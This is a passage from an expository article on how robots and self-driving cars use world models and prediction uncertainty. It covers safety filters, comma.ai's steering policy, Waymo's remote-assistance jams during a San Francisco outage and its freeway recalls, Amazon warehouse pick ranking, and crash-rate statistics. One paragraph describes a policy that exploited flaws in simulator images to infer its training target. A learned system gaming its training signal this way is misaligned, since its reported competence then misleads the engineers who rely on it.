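A robot can also check its world model by predicting the next state, acting, and measuring how far the prediction was from the state its sensors recorded. In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, this prediction error rose 2.08-fold on the slippery floor, where disagreement fell. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, prediction error flagged 85% of the 80-pixel shoves, compared with 6% for disagreement.

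Cao and Bansal built a safety filter around this error. The filter records the distance between each predicted latent state and the one inferred from the next camera images. It uses recent errors to set a radius, $q$, and then looks for the least safe state within that distance of the next prediction:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{\|z-\hat z_{t+1}\|\le q}V(z)$$

Here $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the predicted state and $V$ is the learned safety value. The filter replaces the action if the lowest $V$ in the region around $\hat z_{t+1}$ is too low. The radius of this region grows with recent prediction error, so the filter rarely interferes when predictions have been accurate and checks outcomes further from the prediction when they have been poor.

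The radius starts at its maximum, which Cao and Bansal set from held-out recordings. This maximum keeps the filter from considering states too far from the prediction. The radius then adapts after every step, following a percentile of past errors with a target of covering 80% of new ones. In the experiments, each error outside the radius raised the percentile by four points and each error inside lowered it by one, so three misses in a row would move it from the 80th to the 92nd percentile.

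In the simulated slippery zone where UNISafe failed to prevent a crash, the car moved 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicted. The observed error rose sharply there, and the new filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

In the physical test, a Franka arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed successful and failed attempts with four different filters, for 480 runs in all. When the camera images arrived late, their filter prevented many of the failures, twice as many as the best of the other three. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe also performed well, because the sudden movement was unlike the actions in its training data. This fits the Push-T experiment, where disagreement detected unfamiliar inputs better than it detected changed consequences.

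In one simulated task, where the arm could knock over a vase, UNISafe had fewer failures than Cao and Bansal's filter when they altered the timing of the model or the images. But UNISafe often stalled, and their filter completed more tasks. Their filter takes about 40 milliseconds per step to compute, compared with 17 for UNISafe, but this was fast enough for an arm that acts 15 times per second.

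A small observed error doesn't guarantee that the model is right about what matters, because averaging the error over the whole latent state can easily hide a large mistake in one part of it. Vakalis tested how well LeWorldModel predicted the effect of actions on a running robot's speed. The predicted change in the latent state as a whole closely resembled the real one, but the part that represented speed pointed in almost the wrong direction and was about twice as large as it should have been.

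A model's predicted uncertainty can detect failures at least as well as its observed error. Ward and colleagues compared the two on recordings of a two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre. Predicted uncertainty correctly classified 92.0% of the test recordings as normal or failed, and observed error 87.9%, but there were only 16 recordings, so the difference is less than one recording. In one failure, predicted uncertainty rose before the robot dropped the cable, which is the kind of early warning a planner needs.

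A robot can measure its prediction error only after it has acted. A car travelling at 30 metres per second with ten sensor readings per second covers three metres between readings. If its tyres slip slightly on a patch of ice before a bend, it may detect the error early enough to slow down. But if the error first appears when the car swerves at full speed past a braking van, the car is already skidding by the time it can compare its prediction with what happened.

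The same limitation affects the choice between plans. An error observed while the car brakes reveals little about whether the model is right about swerving, since the car hasn't swerved. A policy such as MPUR never observes the real results of its own actions during training. Both cases need a warning before the action, and disagreement among predictions provides one, while error can be observed only afterward.

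## Road fleets and working robots

Companies such as comma.ai (driver assistance), Waymo (robotaxis), NIO (cars) and Amazon (warehouse robots) already use world models to build products, but their published accounts don't describe a planner that penalizes uncertain predictions. Such planners may still be in daily use, because companies keep much of their software secret and may use other names for similar methods. The closest documented cases, such as a policy trained inside a world model or a car that asks for help when it is unsure, use only part of the method.

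### A steering policy trained in a learned simulator

comma.ai develops openpilot, an open-source program that steers ordinary cars while the driver supervises. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe how they trained its steering policy inside a world model and released it to users. They believe it was the first policy of this kind on real roads. The world model learned from 400,000 one-minute recordings, or about 6,700 hours of driving. It predicts the next camera image from earlier images and the car's movement.

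Goff and colleagues keep the rollouts realistic by giving the model one second of the recording from up to seven seconds later, along with the past images. If the policy lets the car drift half a metre to the right, the model has to generate images that lead back to where the human driver ended up. The model also predicts a path back, which the policy learns to copy.

This training gives the policy less incentive to exploit the model's errors. Unlike the unpenalized highway policy, this policy is not trained to lower a driving cost, so a false prediction of an empty road would not benefit it. The training resembles expert matching in this respect.

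The policy could still use flaws in the images to infer the correction it was being trained to make. This happened in an older simulator, which warped recorded images to show the view from a new position. The flaws grew with the distance from the recorded path, so they revealed the expected correction. Goff and colleagues responded by adding noise to the policy's image features, which limits them to about 700 bits per step. A number whose signal is only as strong as the noise carries at most half a bit, so 1,400 such numbers would reach the limit.

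Small errors can also build up from one predicted image to the next. In 30% of training samples, Goff and colleagues added noise to the past images but labelled them as clean, which taught the model to recover from its own mistakes. They call this step essential. Still, when they forced the simulated car half a metre sideways, the images showed a smaller shift. Ensemble disagreement would miss this error if all the members shared it.

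The paper compares three policies in a separate driving simulator and on recorded drives.

| Test | Imitation only | Warped recordings | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled in the lane (24 scenarios) | 5 | 24 | 24 |
| Completed a lane change (20 scenarios) | 8 | 20 | 19 |
| Average error against recorded paths | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The imitation policy matched the recordings most closely but drove the worst, much as one-step imitation did on the highway. The world model did no better than the simpler simulator in these tests.

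A group of 500 users drove with the two simulator-trained policies on the road for about two months, while a conventional program controlled the cars' speed. The world-model policy made 40,026 trips and steered for 52% of the distance, compared with 48% for the other policy. These figures measure how much people used the system, which also depends on their routes and habits. Goff and colleagues report no crash rates.

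The car does not use the world model on the road. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes this as normal and says the finished policy reacts to what it currently observes. As with MPUR, a penalty during training would therefore not make the car more careful in an unfamiliar scene.

### World models at Waymo and NIO

*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. The simulator produces camera images and laser measurements of events that a fleet rarely or never records, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Engineers can also change a recorded drive to test whether the car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding. In the announcement, Waymo doesn't present the model as a planner that runs in the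 car and doesn't mention an uncertainty penalty.

NIO comes closest to claiming that a production car plans with a world model. Global China EV's *5 major updates we learned at NIO in Shanghai event* reports that the NIO World Model can work through 216 possible scenarios in a tenth of a second to find the best decision. But ChinaEVHome's *Can NIO's World Model Compete with Tesla and Li Auto?* (2025) describes the foundation version as a training model, not the one that runs in vehicles. EVMagz describes a later version that combines a world model with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

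S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Nio rolls out NWM assisted-driving update to more than 700,000 cars* reports that the update covers cars up to four years old. These accounts don't explain how the software scores the 216 scenarios, so it is unclear whether it lowers a scenario's score for uncertainty.

### When a whole fleet is unsure at once

Waymo's cars act on uncertainty, but by a different mechanism. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), a car that is unsure how to proceed contacts a remote team for advice, but the remote operator does not take control. The planner by Filos and colleagues similarly asks an expert for help.

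On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for confirmation and wait for the answer. This worked well for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual number, answers took longer, and some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

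The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of these stops, the car resumed driving by itself. Some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates how many the confirmation requests caused.

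The San Francisco County Transportation Authority writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure appears to count stops, not cars. It also reports that staff or emergency workers had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. At least three cars hindered emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

A simple calculation shows how quickly such a system can fail. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote assistants, and each request takes half a minute to answer. The team can then handle 40 requests a minute. If each car asks once every two hours, there are only about seven requests a minute. If each car asks after every ten minutes of driving, the queue grows until 400 cars are waiting. The other 400 then send 40 requests a minute, which is all the team can handle, and each request takes about ten minutes to resolve. (These numbers are invented. Waymo declined to tell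 the city how many cars each remote operator serves.)

The cars' requests were correlated because the same power cut affected them all. An uncertainty penalty could cause a similar jam even without a queue for help. Cars with the same software have the same gaps in their training data, so fresh snow could make hundreds of them slow down or stop together. Stopping may be safest for one car, but if every car stops, they may block an ambulance. A penalty weight chosen in tests of a single car can therefore be too high for a fleet.

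An analysis from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing a street might require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and remote staff treat each car as independent.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a whole region as having no power, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. One label can thus answer the same question for hundreds of cars, but a mistaken label would mislead all of them.

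Too little caution can also affect many cars in a fleet. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the US road safety agency NHTSA, describes how seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes on 18 May 2026. The software had failed to recognize the construction zone or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The remedy includes making cars slow down when they detect a possible construction zone.

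In another case, a Waymo car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists this failure to stop as a defect. A planner that only penalizes possible flooding could behave this way if driving on slowly scored better than stopping, while a rule against entering such water would stop the car. The report doesn't describe the planner, so the cause may be different.

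Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that three more Waymo cars entered a closed section of freeway on 5 November, after the construction-zone remedy. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways six days later, and Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere.

### How working robots choose a grasp

Warehouse robots provide better evidence about daily use, because they repeat a short task millions of times. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes Amazon's Robin arms, which lift packages from a pile with suction cups. The software predicts the probability that each possible pick will succeed and ranks the picks by that probability. It looks only one pick ahead and doesn't predict how the pile will change, so it isn't a world model.

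The prediction is the average of five models. Li and colleagues write that such ensembles capture uncertainty well and give more conservative predictions, but they base this on anecdotal studies. Averaging also doesn't penalize uncertainty. Suppose all five models predict a 90% chance of success for one pick, while for another, four predict 99% and the fifth predicts 59%. The averages are 90% and 91%, so the arm tries the second pick. The standard deviation for that pick is 16 percentage points, and subtracting half of it would lower the score to 83%, so the arm would choose the first pick instead.

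In a fleet-wide test with about 1.16 million picks per method, the learned ranking succeeded on 93.73% of picks, compared with 92.28% for hand-written ranking rules. That is about 19% fewer failures, and with so many picks, chance can't explain the difference. But Li and colleagues didn't compare the ensemble with a single model, or a score that penalizes disagreement with an average.

A simple way of staying with familiar actions is to keep Robin's picks near the centre of the package, where it had historically picked. With the learned ranking, this restriction gave a success rate of 93.73%, compared with 93.10% when the arm could pick anywhere on the package. Familiarity may not be the reason, since suction cups near the centre may also hold better. Training on more varied picks made the predictions more accurate, especially for picks away from the centre.

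Many of the remaining failures had causes the models couldn't observe, such as worn suction cups. Five models that lack this information may all predict success with little disagreement, much like the predictors on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor.

Later Amazon work improved the picks themselves. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) describes a model that adjusts each pick's position and choice of suction cups. The model reduced failures by 20% over more than two million picks in test cells. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) explains why failures shouldn't all count equally. Leaving an item in its container does little harm because the arm can try again, but damaging or dropping one can be expensive. An uncertainty penalty would be most useful for picks that risk an expensive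 failure.

The method in *Picking Bins Empty* (2026), used in a factory trial, comes closer to an explicit penalty. An industrial arm stores grasps and ranks them by the Wilson score, which accounts for the number of attempts as well as the success rate. The score is usually the lower end of a confidence interval. With that version, a grasp that worked in both of its two attempts scores 0.34 and one that worked in 45 of 50 scores 0.79, so the arm would rank the second grasp higher despite its lower success rate.

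This method penalizes a lack of data without using a world model or an ensemble. The arm checks each result by measuring how far the gripper has closed, so the estimate is based on real outcomes. A neural network proposes grasps at other stages of the process so that the arm keeps trying new ones.

*An Autonomous Adaptive Learning System for Robotic Grasping in the Circular Factory* (2026) is about grasping used products, whose surfaces may be worn or damaged. It argues that a robot choosing a grasp must separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and cites earlier work that used epistemic uncertainty to guide robots towards informative grasps rather than to penalize uncertain ones.

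### How far a car must drive to show that it is safe

Crashes are much rarer than failed picks, so it takes far more driving to measure them. If a car crashes at an average rate of $r$ per kilometre, the probability of no crash in $n$ kilometres is $e^{-rn}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a crash-free record would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-rn}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad r=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

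Waymo's safety data cover 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver through June 2026. The table gives Waymo's crash rates, and its estimates for human drivers in the same areas, as kilometres per crash. It also shows how far a new system would have to drive without a crash to demonstrate a lower rate.

| Type of crash | Humans: one per | Crash-free distance needed | Waymo: one per | Crash-free distance needed |
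|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.43 million km | 1.3 million km | 2.4 million km | 7.2 million km |
| Airbag deployment | 1.0 million km | 3.0 million km | 5.5 million km | 17 million km |
| Serious injury or death | 7.7 million km | 23 million km | about 145 million km | about 440 million km |

Waymo's figure for serious injuries is based on about three crashes, so it is very uncertain. The human rates are also estimates, partly because people don't report every crash to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, reaches a similar conclusion about Waymo's cars. It estimates that they had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles, or one per 1.3 million kilometres.

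Research tests are far shorter. If all of the roughly 560 test cars on Interstate 80 had driven as far as the recorded humans without a crash, they would have covered 117 kilometres, and the upper bound on their crash rate would be one per 39 kilometres. That test counts any contact as a crash, while the table includes only more serious crashes. But even if only one contact in 100 injured someone, the test would be about 100 times too short to show that the cars match the human injury rate. The physical model car covered at most about two kilometres per setting.

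If trips using comma.ai's world-model policy averaged 15 kilometres, the policy would have steered for about 315,000 kilometres. Even without a single crash, the upper bound on its crash rate would be one per 105,000 kilometres, which is too high to show that it matched human drivers on injuries. The crash record would also depend on the people supervising the policy.

The formula assumes that the roads and software stay the same. Waymo's human comparison rates exclude freeways, so its good record in that comparison doesn't contradict California's freeway ban. A software update can also change the crash rate. If seven cars make the same mistake on the same day, those mistakes are not independent events.

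Measuring the effect of an uncertainty penalty would take longer still, because engineers would have to compare two versions of the same car. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between crash rates $r_1$ and $r_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each version must drive about

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,(r_1+r_2)}{(r_1-r_2)^2}$$

kilometres. Starting from Waymo's injury rate, a penalty that halved it would require about 113 million kilometres per version. A 13% reduction, like the one in fast crashes that Kahn and colleagues measured with their model car, would require about two billion.

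A warehouse could finish such a test much sooner. Detecting a fall in Robin's failure rate from 6.27% to 6.00% would take about 250,000 picks in total. At five million packages a day, the fleet handles that many in a little over an hour.
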